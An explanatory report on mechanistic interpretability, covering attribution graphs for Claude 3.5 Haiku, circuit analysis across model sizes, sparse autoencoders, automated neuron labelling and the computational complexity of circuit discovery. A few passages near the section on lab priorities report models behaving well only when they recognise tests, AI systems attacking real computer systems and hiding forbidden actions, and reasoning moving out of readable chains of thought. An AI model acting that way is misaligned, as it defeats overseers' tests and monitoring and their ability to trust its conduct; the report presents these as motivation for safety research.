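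They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for Haiku's neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the neuron layers' outputs from their inputs instead of copying a layer's activations. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that neuron layer and all later ones. The researchers replaced the neurons with these features to get a replacement model, which they hoped would be easier to follow.

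The largest replacement for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. It reproduced the neuron layers' outputs with an error of 21.7 percent. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues found that a replacement with 10 million features chose the same next token as the original half of the time. They excluded the easiest tokens by testing only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence.

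A stand-in that is so often wrong cannot explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They add error terms that make up the difference between the features' output and that of the real neurons. They also fix the attention weights and the normalisation at the values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, and the direct influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

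influence = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two features

The weight includes every fixed route through the attention heads and the residual stream. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 3 and its weight to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" is 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to that feature's input. An attribution graph is a diagram of all these influences. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the parts of the graph that matter least for the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and other nodes, and loses about 20 percent of what the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. Researchers then name the features and group similar ones by hand.

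Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised this answer from a similar sentence, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas. The graph contained the two-step route, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so both routes contributed to the answer.

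The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's account on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which features stood for California. When they substituted those for the Texas features in the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Features for some places that were not US states had to be made stronger before the answer changed, perhaps because they fitted the circuit less naturally.

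Haiku's addition was less tidy than the small clock network's. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it adds, the model describes a different method. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, which has the same tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

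### What the graphs missed

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs show only a small part of what the model did.

Many of the failures come from fixing the attention weights. The graph then shows what an attention head copied from a token, but not why the head attended to that token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and its graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. The useful explanation is that the head attended to whatever had followed "Aunt" before, which researchers had already worked out in much smaller models using older methods. When Haiku answered "(B)" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced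 the answer to the "B" in the question but did not show how the model had picked 1945.

In other cases, the error terms hide the part of the computation that researchers want to explain. Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software even though someone had disguised the request with misspellings and odd capitals. The graph consisted almost entirely of error terms at the disguised words, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

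The names that researchers give to features can also mislead them. In the addition study, they could check a feature against every two-digit sum, and found that they had mislabelled several when relying on ordinary text. For instance, they had labelled a feature for "6 plus 9" as one for sums ending in 5. Few subjects allow such a complete check. Ameisen and colleagues also collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found that no single feature was active in all of them, so the label "say 'during'" would have been too broad for any one feature.

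They also compared how the replacement and the original responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes were fairly similar, at about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew much larger in later layers. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that finding nothing wrong with a model using these methods would be only slight evidence that the model was safe.

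### Newer tools

In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of open models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two members of its fellowship programme, wrote it. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind later published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can view the graphs.

Arora and colleagues avoided the most resource-intensive step, training a transcoder, by tracing influence between the model's own neurons. For each input, they treat the nonlinear steps as fixed, and one backward pass through the network then gives a score for every neuron. Their circuit for state capitals resembled the one in Haiku. But they too hold the attention weights fixed while tracing, so their scores do not explain why a head attends to one token and not another. *ADAG* (2026) automates the naming and grouping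 that researchers did by hand for the Dallas graph.

Each graph for Haiku explained the choice of one token. At an hour or two per graph, explaining every token of a 5,000-token answer would take one person two and a half to five years of full-time work. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes a way to make one graph for a whole conversational turn. In one test, a model received twelve paragraphs of instructions and was asked eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. In every case, the targeted paragraph influenced the reply more than it did when the question was neutral. The method helps locate the instruction that mattered, but it reveals much less about mechanism than the Dallas study did.

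### What the work demands of a person

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that understanding the circuits for one prompt took a few hours of human effort, even when the prompt was only tens of words long. Lindsey and colleagues are a little more optimistic, saying that a trained researcher can spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours, with further time for tests. But only about a quarter of prompts yielded a useful explanation. If the unsuccessful attempts also took two hours each, one useful explanation would take about eight hours, before any testing.

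These hours leave out the work of building the tools. The addition and name-completion papers have five authors each, while the Haiku paper has 27, and its acknowledgements list further teams who trained the models and ran the computers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder for an open model with 2 billion parameters also takes about 210 hours of computing on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. For a model with 9 billion parameters and a larger transcoder, the estimate is 3,844 hours, or more than five months on a single chip. Haiku's weights are not public, so nobody outside Anthropic could have done the same study.

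People who cannot train a transcoder depend on ones that others have released. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models respond to people who mention suicide, could not make graphs for the main models it evaluated, because they lacked open weights or matching transcoders. It used three small open models instead. One had no transcoders either, so the study analysed that model's replies with a related model. It describes its graphs as showing which concepts recur, not what causes a response.

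The mathematics varies from case to case. Anyone can follow the circuit for "Mary" and "John" in words, but finding it took linear algebra, and making an attribution graph takes calculus as well. Explaining the clock network also required Fourier analysis, and explaining multiplication required a less common version of it. Researchers have to recognise which tool fits, often from only a pattern in a plot. They also need to program well enough to stop a network partway through a calculation, change its activations and let it continue. For Haiku, the team also had to spread the transcoder's training over many chips.

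Researchers seem to learn much of this from one another. Nanda, who worked out the clock algorithm, thanked Anthropic's interpretability team for mentoring and wrote that the investigation would never have happened without it. Two of the lead researchers on the Haiku papers mentored the fellows who wrote the public software. The Haiku papers come with an interactive viewer, which Lindsey and colleagues warn takes some time to learn to use well. The tutorials on Neuronpedia include a two-part video series called "Attribution Graphs for Dummies".

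Outsiders report struggling even with the written material. In a blog post also titled *Circuit Tracing*, a reader of an earlier paper on transcoder circuits calls it beautifully written but admits to struggling with its mathematics and methods. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* is an educated outsider's attempt to keep track of the jargon. It finds the field "more intimidating than ever" now that researchers have given up on a single method and use many. These anecdotes are little evidence of how long training takes. Few people do this work in any case. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates the equivalent of 100 to 200 people working full time.

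## Whether larger networks are harder to explain

The most complete explanations so far are of small networks. Researchers have explained nearly everything about the clock network, and they understand the name-completion circuit best in GPT-2 small. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 20,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Size alone doesn't necessarily make a single behaviour harder to trace, because a large model might use only a few of its parts for it. But describing the whole model will take more work, unless the parts become easier to describe as their number grows.

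### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied the standard methods to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. To answer a multiple-choice question, the model has to pick the right answer and then output the letter in front of it. The researchers studied only the step from the answer to the letter.

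The researchers could not have used a smaller model from the same family instead of Chinchilla, because the smaller ones fail at this step. The table shows how often three models answered exam-style questions correctly, scored once on their choice of letter and once on their choice among the answer texts.

| Model size | Right letter | Right text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
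| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would give 25 percent. The middle model scored higher than that on the answer texts but barely higher on the letters, which suggests that it had learned some of the answers but could not match them to letters. Lieberum and colleagues think this matching ability appears only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, not because matching is hard for a network.

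Each of Chinchilla's 80 layers has 64 attention heads and one neuron layer, which makes 5,200 parts that write to the residual stream at the last token. If we hold the normalisation fixed, the final logits are a sum of what these parts add, so the researchers could measure each part's direct contribution without running the model again for each one. Averaged over 128 questions, 45 parts (32 heads and 13 neuron layers) made up 80 percent of the direct contributions in favour of the right letter. The researchers then ran the model on one question but replaced the outputs of these 45 parts with their outputs on another question. This recovered almost all of the model's performance on the second question.

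The researchers found these parts with existing methods, although the parts are only the last stage of the circuit. Working out what they represent was harder. One group of heads reads from the label of the right answer and copies that letter to the output. Each head finds the label by comparing its query with the labels' keys. On ordinary questions, the researchers could reduce the queries and keys to three numbers each without making the heads worse at finding the label. The three numbers seemed to stand for an item's place in the list, such as "third". But this explained only part of what the heads did when random letters replaced A, B, C and D, even though changing the letters doesn't change an item's place in the list.

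This result doesn't show that size caused the difficulty. Wang and colleagues also failed to explain why some heads in GPT-2 small read from the positions they do, and no smaller Chinchilla model did the task well enough for a comparison.

### One circuit in models of several sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits in models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The models came from Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved at 154 points during training. The models had to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, choose "he" or "she" for a named person, make a verb agree with its subject, and name a year later than one already mentioned. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

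The models completed names in much the same way whatever their size. Name mover heads appeared at a similar stage in all of them, after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training. Some heads later stopped performing their function and others took it over, but the procedure stayed the same. Larger models used larger circuits to carry out this procedure, but the same explanation in words, such as "discard the name that occurs twice and output the other", can still apply to them.

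The details may still differ between networks. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the score of the right name. In Pythia, similar heads help because both names already have high scores when the heads act, and the heads lower the score of the repeated name.

Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that even small models could do, which made it more likely that size would matter little. All but the smallest model ended up about equally good at these tasks, so the larger models had no extra ability that needed explaining. Chinchilla's skill with letters, by contrast, exists only in the large model.

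Limits on computing also kept Pythia's models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters out of the circuit search, even though the researchers used a fast method that estimates the importance of every connection in a fixed number of runs. Activation patching is more accurate, but it needs more runs as a model grows. Researchers seldom use Wang and colleagues' test of whether a circuit is complete, partly because it takes so much computing. So even if people can find a circuit in a very large model, they may have weaker evidence that it is the right one. Removal tests may be an exception, since Gupta and colleagues found them more accurate in larger models on the name task.

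### Narrower neurons, and more of them

Cammarata, whose audits suggested that most neurons have one main meaning, argues that individual neurons are easier to understand in larger networks. Part of the evidence comes from versions of the improved InceptionV1, an image network, which Cammarata trained across a 300-fold range of sizes and found broadly understandable at every size. A single neuron in a small version might cover many kinds of car, while a larger version has several neurons that each cover a particular kind. A narrow neuron's examples look more alike, so a person can see more quickly what they have in common.

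The essay also argues that explanations support each other, as answers do in a crossword. Suppose we think a neuron detects cars. If the neurons that feed into it detect wheels and windscreens, the label becomes more believable, and if they detect fur, we should reconsider. A larger network offers more of these checks. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi reports Cammarata's conclusion that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most, such as those involved in deception. The essay's most optimistic conclusion is that studying neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, though it calls this highly speculative.

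A crossword has one solution, but Méloux and colleagues found hundreds of consistent interpretations for circuits of just a few neurons. A wrong label for one neuron can also make wrong labels for its neighbours look right. And if twenty specialised neurons replace one neuron that responds to cars in general, someone has to write and check twenty descriptions, even if each is easier to write.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) measured how well people could interpret parts of nine image models with the two most widely used methods. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the parts easier to interpret. The newest models seemed harder to interpret than older ones, which the researchers took as a hint that designers had given up interpretability for accuracy.

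That seems to contradict Cammarata, who credits newer designs with making InceptionV1's last layer readable, but the two projects made different comparisons. Zimmermann and colleagues compared a varied set of models, which can differ in design as well as size. Cammarata changed the size of one design, which isolates the effect of size better, but a single specialist who had studied such networks for years judged the versions understandable. Running Zimmermann's experiment on Cammarata's networks would show whether other people find them as clear.

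The evidence for language models is still limited. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper. Hindustan Times wrote in October 2026 that it was too early to tell whether the approach would work for the millions of neurons in the most advanced models.

### What it costs to cover a whole model

Researchers can also measure the effect of size with sparse autoencoders, by checking how much of a model's behaviour survives when a list of features replaces its activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network. Their design keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. This replaces a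 penalty on activity that tends to make features look weaker than they are.

When the researchers put the rebuilt activations into GPT-4, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power. A more common score makes the same result look almost perfect:

score = (loss with zeros − loss with rebuilt activations) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

Here "zeros" means replacing the whole residual stream with zeros, which ruins the model's predictions. Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss with zeros is 12 and the loss with rebuilt activations is 2.18. The score is then 9.82 ÷ 10, or 98.2 percent, the GPT-4 autoencoder's actual score. Almost any replacement scores well compared with zeros, so Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with computing power.

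"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" trained autoencoders on smaller models of the same design as GPT-4. With the same number of active features per token, autoencoders for larger models needed more features in total to reach the same accuracy, and adding features improved accuracy more slowly. This is the most direct evidence that size makes a model harder to describe, at least with this tool.

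Longer lists of features take much more computing to learn. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens an autoencoder needed grew roughly as the length of the list to the power 0.65. If the work per token grows in proportion to the length, a list ten times as long takes about 45 times as much computing (10 × 10^0.65). Features can also go unused. In an earlier autoencoder with 34 million features, only 12 million were still becoming active by the end of training, although Gao and colleagues reduced the unused share to 7 percent in theirs.

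Even a longer list of features may never fully reproduce the activations. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to the GPT-4 results includes some error that does not shrink as the list grows, possibly because the activations contain other kinds of structure that such features do not capture. With 32 active features per token, this remaining error is about a fifth of the error from always guessing the average activations.

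Part of this problem comes from the autoencoder rather than GPT-4. Someone who describes the model's own neurons doesn't have to reconstruct the model's activity, so no information is lost before the descriptions begin. The descriptions can still be wrong or incomplete, and a larger model requires more of them.

Google DeepMind (2025) made a much broader effort with Gemma Scope 2, a free set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by the team that made the tools, they include sparse autoencoders for every layer of every model, with separate versions for the models tuned for chat. To make them, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total, at least 37 times as many as the largest model has.

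Recorded activations quickly take up a lot of storage. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per token in its residual stream. At two bytes per number, recording one layer's stream for a billion tokens takes about 8 terabytes, and the model has 32 layers. However, storage grows more slowly than the model, because doubling a transformer's width quadruples the parameters in its layers but only doubles the numbers recorded per token. Once tools for explaining a model exist, other researchers can use them without repeating the work. But the largest Gemma 3 model has only about a hundredth as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

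### How AI systems take over the labelling

A list of features or neurons is of little use without descriptions. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, and a person who described one a minute would need about 13 years of full-time work. AI systems can describe thousands of neurons at once, so the limit becomes researchers' budget for computing.

As in OpenAI's 2023 project, a language model writes each neuron's description, and a program tests it on new text with a model's help. Testing can easily take more computation than writing. If the testing model reads 20 passages of 250 tokens for each neuron, it must read 8 billion tokens to test every neuron in Qwen3-32B.

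These systems improved quickly. Researchers did the naming and grouping by hand for Claude 3.5 Haiku in early 2025. A year later ADAG did it automatically, and by November 2026 Goodfire's agents were running their own experiments on neurons. In the Goodfire study, Tigges and colleagues also found that most of a neuron's influence on the rest of the network comes from its strongest activations, roughly the top 3 percent on the positive side and the bottom 3 percent on the negative side.

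People still have to interpret the scores, because a neuron's description can do well in a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages and still be a poor guide to where the neuron is active in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and a model using the description to judge passages is right 95 percent of the time on both active and inactive ones. Among 100,000 passages, the model would pick out 95 of the 100 active ones but also 4,995 inactive ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its picks would be right.

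Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop". This explanation covered most of the places where the feature was active (high recall), but also many where it was inactive (low precision). They found that such errors get worse as features become more specific. If neurons in larger models are more specific, as Cammarata believes, automated descriptions of them could also get worse, even though a person would find the neurons easier to recognise.

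Measuring precision with a large language model takes a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues therefore tried a program that needs less and writes explanations as patterns of words. It takes a passage that activates a feature, shortens it from the front for as long as the feature stays active, and then checks which of the remaining words it can replace with a blank. For one feature, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they were almost always right but missed nearly half of the cases. For another, both figures were about 0.05, probably because no simple pattern of words described the feature.

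A person also has to notice what an automated tool cannot detect. The tool that Cammarata used on one language model reported that a neuron for the Titanic had several unrelated functions. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it analyzed only the text before each activation. Running it on more neurons would not have revealed the problem, because it would have made the same mistake on every neuron of this kind.

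Groups in an attribution graph need similar checks. If a program puts twelve features together and names the group "Texas", a reader no longer sees how the features differ, and one of them may be about cowboys. A program can test the name by suppressing the group, as the Haiku researchers did, but a person has to decide whether this experiment would show that a name is wrong.

### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

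On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had turned from trying to reverse engineer networks completely to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that near-complete explanations still seemed far out of reach, while partial ones had already helped with safety. The team now starts from a practical problem and measures its progress on a "proxy task", which has a clear score and stands in for the real goal.

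Its leading example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour, the rate came out at 0 percent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user":

direction = activations on the test prompt − activations on the real-user prompt

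new activations = original activations − strength × direction

With this change, the model misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases. Computing the direction takes only two short runs, however many neurons the model has, and doesn't require knowing what any of them represent. According to Nanda in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, earlier work on complete explanations contributed nothing to this success. The method does not explain how the model recognises a test, so it explains much less than a circuit would.

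The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was another reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them and at first tried to make them rebuild activations more accurately, but Nanda recalls learning little from this. The team learned more from practical tasks. Autoencoders helped researchers come up with explanations that nobody had thought of. When researchers already knew which concept they were looking for, simpler methods worked better, such as a single weighted sum of activations trained to detect it. The team had also expected detectors built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false.

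*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows that more ambitious work could succeed with time and investment, and it does not ask others to stop. One reader replied that major discoveries tend to come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their theories. The team still explores, but after about two weeks it looks for a task that can show whether the exploration found anything true and useful. It also released Gemma Scope 2 less than three weeks after the announcement, although it had given basic research on such tools a lower priority.

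Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now focuses on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a network completely has proved difficult, while tools that translate activations into text look more promising.

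Lindsey's other reasons relate more to what models now do. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to find out what led to such behaviour and cannot wait for a full explanation of the network.

Lindsey is also concerned that models increasingly reason without writing down their steps. Many models write a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. People and monitoring programs can read these steps without looking inside the network. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

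When Haiku answered the question about Dallas, it wrote only "Austin", and researchers needed a replacement model with millions of features to find the intermediate step. If Haiku had first written "Dallas is in Texas", anyone could have seen a plausible step, although they could not have been sure that the answer depended on it. The more steps a model can take without writing them down, the more of its reasoning people can find only by looking inside it. Improvement in unwritten reasoning may not be an effect of size, since changes in training could also produce it. Neither company publishes the parameter counts that would help to separate the two explanations.

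## Mathematical limits on explaining a network

Better tools and more trained researchers would reduce many of the difficulties described so far. But even an expert who knew every weight, never made a mistake and had a fast computer could need longer than the age of the universe to answer some questions about a network. Other questions would have several answers that fit equally well.

### Reasons that guarantee an output

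Suppose a bank approves a loan if this score is at least 4:

score = 4 × steady job + 3 × owns a home + 2 × old account − 3 × missed payment

Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An applicant with a steady job, a home, an old account and no missed payments scores 9 and gets the loan. The job and the lack of missed payments are enough to get the loan, because the applicant would still score 4 without the home and the old account.

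A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose actual values guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are. All the inputs together are always a sufficient reason, so people usually want the shortest one. There may be more than one of those. For example, an applicant's job and payment record might guarantee a loan, but the job and home might also be enough, even with a missed payment.

To check a proposed reason for the bank formula's output, we give every input outside that reason its least favourable value and compute the score once. This shortcut fails for the XOR network because x1's least favourable value depends on x2.

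Without a shortcut, we have to try every combination of the free inputs. With 100 free yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^100 combinations (about 1.3 × 10^30), and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. Text allows far more combinations. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens.

### The same questions for simpler models

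Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, asked whether a cleverer method could avoid this search. They compared linear models, decision diagrams and networks with several layers of ReLU neurons, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. A linear model compares a weighted sum with a threshold, as the bank does. A decision diagram is a flow chart of questions about the inputs in which no route repeats a question. Decision trees are a special case of decision diagrams.

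Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows as they get larger. The comparison uses five classes:

- P contains the questions that some method always answers in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.
- NP contains the questions for which anyone can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". A completed Sudoku is evidence that the puzzle has a solution.
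- coNP contains the questions for which anyone can quickly check the evidence for a "no". One counterexample is enough to show that a set of inputs does not guarantee the output.
- Σ₂ᵖ includes questions that ask whether some choice works whatever happens afterwards, such as whether any ten inputs guarantee the output whatever the others are.
- #P contains problems of counting solutions.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. No known method solves a complete problem for any of the last four classes within the limit that defines P.

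| Question | Linear model | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that changes the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs guarantee the output? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| What is the shortest sufficient reason? | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With these inputs fixed, how many combinations of the others give a "yes"? | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

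Networks were harder than decision diagrams on all four questions and harder than linear models on three. On the fourth, which involves a count, a fast method can estimate the answer for a linear model to any desired accuracy, but under standard assumptions no such method exists for networks. Neither of the simpler models was easier than the other on every question. The problem of finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, although a person can follow any single decision in a small tree from top to bottom.

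Networks are hard in this sense because they can represent any logical puzzle. In the XOR network, h2 already computes a logical "and", and a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − x) acts as a logical "not". Barceló and colleagues show how to build any logical formula from such neurons. One could therefore build a network that reads a completed Sudoku grid and returns 1 if the grid obeys all the rules and 0 if it doesn't. When a puzzle is filled in wrongly, the printed clues alone are a sufficient reason for the 0 only if the puzzle has no solution. Anyone who could always check sufficient reasons quickly could also tell quickly whether a puzzle of any size has a solution.

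These classes do not separate shallow networks from deep ones, because all the hardness results already hold for networks with a few layers. To compare depths, Barceló and colleagues used a finer theory that treats the number of allowed input changes as small and separate from the size of the network. They proved that, for any positive whole number t, finding the smallest change is easier for networks with 3t + 3 layers than for those with 9t + 27. With t = 1, this compares 6 layers with 36. The result requires weights with few digits and an unproved assumption about the finer classes, and it does not imply that every added layer makes a network harder to explain.

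### Finding the smallest circuit

Sufficient reasons concern a network's inputs, but interpretability researchers mostly look for circuits inside the network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed that search for multilayer networks in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. A network with 100 neurons has about 1.3 × 10^30 possible sets of neurons, the same as the number of combinations of 100 inputs.

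One way to explain a network is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its output by itself. Deciding whether a circuit below a given size does this for one input is NP-complete. For all possible inputs, it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. It is also NP-complete to find a small set of neurons whose removal, or whose replacement with other activations, changes the output for a single input or a given set of inputs. Counting the circuits that work is #P-complete, so when a search finds one circuit, it is hard to tell whether it missed many others.

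Adolfi and colleagues also showed that finding a short sufficient reason remains hard even for a network with only one hidden layer. This is consistent with the result on depth, because a problem can be hard for shallow networks and harder still for deep ones.

Approximation doesn't make the search for the smallest circuit tractable either, though an almost minimal circuit would often be good enough. Adolfi and colleagues proved this for five kinds of approximation, including circuits within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, circuits within a fixed percentage of its size, and methods that are only usually right.

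A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values, once fixed, guarantee the model's output. If the output only has to be highly probable, fixing more inputs can lower that probability, according to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026). Suppose a model returns 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and the actual input is (0, 1). With neither input fixed, three of the four combinations give 1. With the first fixed at 0, only one of the two remaining combinations does. With both fixed, the output is certain. A search that adds or drops one input at a time can therefore stop too early.

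### The unproved assumptions

Most of these results matter in practice only if P and NP differ. If they were equal, a method within P's limit would exist for every problem in the table, except perhaps the #P-complete counting problems. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody had proved it by December 2026. In November, AI models proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of the claim, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that this does not settle the original question. Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) points out that even a proof that P equals NP might not provide a method fast enough to use.

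A related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, held that the work needed to solve a standard kind of logical puzzle, called 3-SAT, must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it in October 2026. The new method still takes more steps than P allows, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, so the results in the table stand.

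The more detailed results about depth are less certain. Adolfi and colleagues need a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP to conclude that shallow networks remain hard to explain. The exponential time hypothesis implied that assumption, so the hypothesis's failure removes one reason to believe the assumption but doesn't show that it is false.

### Are trained networks as hard as the worst case?

A hardness proof shows that no method is fast on every network, but a particular network may still be easy to explain. The widened XOR network, for example, had 8,000,001 parameters but could be described in one line. The proofs rely on networks built to encode difficult puzzles, and gradient descent may seldom produce anything like them. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case and suggest looking for properties that better predict how hard a model is to explain in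 practice.

Adolfi and colleagues agree that trained networks could have a helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Existing search methods often return circuits that include unnecessary neurons or stop matching the network on new inputs. These failures could mean that the problem is hard in practice, or that the methods are poor.

People also solve many NP-complete problems in practice. After decades of improvement, programs for solving logical puzzles often succeed on large cases despite the worst-case results. Researchers can efficiently translate the search for a circuit that works on one input into such a puzzle. They can't do the same for a circuit that must work on all inputs, unless Σ₂ᵖ is no harder than NP.

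In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) tested how far such programs can go. They removed parts of small image networks one at a time, keeping each removal only if the remaining circuit still matched the full network. To check the match, they joined the network and the circuit at the input and had a program prove that the two outputs could not differ by more than a set amount for any image in a small region around the sample images. The usual check compares outputs only on the samples themselves.

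| Images | Time with samples | Circuits that held in the whole region | Time with proofs | Circuits that held in the whole region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 seconds | 19% | 10 minutes | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 0.1 seconds | 28% | 17 minutes | 100% |
| Everyday objects | 0.2 seconds | 47% | 50 minutes | 100% |

The proven circuits were only slightly larger, with an average of about 16 neurons for the digits, compared with 13 for those found without proof. Most circuits that passed the usual check failed for some image very close to the ones tested, and an exact method could fix this in minutes. But the guarantee covers only small regions around chosen images, and Hadad and colleagues say that current proof programs can't handle the most advanced models.

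### Questions with faster answers

An expert can also settle for what Adolfi and colleagues call a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. To find one, we put the neurons in any order and remove the first half. If the output stays the same, we remove more, and if it changes, we put some back. Each test halves the number of neurons that could be the breaking point, until only one is left. For the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small, this takes about 16 tests. The resulting circuit may still contain thousands of neurons that do nothing useful.

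Adolfi and colleagues suggest that many automated tools are effectively solving the easier problem of finding quasi-minimal circuits. One popular tool goes through a network's components one by one and removes those whose removal has little effect. Because the tool is fast, it can't always find a circuit with no unnecessary parts unless P equals NP, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones.

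Finding every neuron that is active for one list of examples and inactive for another is also in P, because it only requires running the network once on each example. The answer applies only to those examples, and descriptions of neurons in general have the same limitation.

Checking for backups is manageable if researchers already have a short list of candidate heads. In GPT-2 small, the three name mover heads and their eight backups can be present or absent in 2^11 = 2,048 combinations, and a computer can try them all. For all 144 heads in the model, there are about 2 × 10^43 combinations, which is too many to try.

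Another option is to explain an output only for inputs that switch on the same neurons. In the XOR network, both neurons are active at (1, 1) and stay active as long as the inputs add up to more than 1. Within that region, the output is 2 minus the sum of the inputs. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) computes such regions for larger networks. Running the network once identifies the region, and the method then removes redundant conditions by solving a standard optimisation problem for each neuron. In the XOR network, the condition that keeps h1 active is redundant because it follows from the one for h2. Explaining why the network did not give some other output can be much harder, because the method may have to search up to 2^n regions for n neurons.

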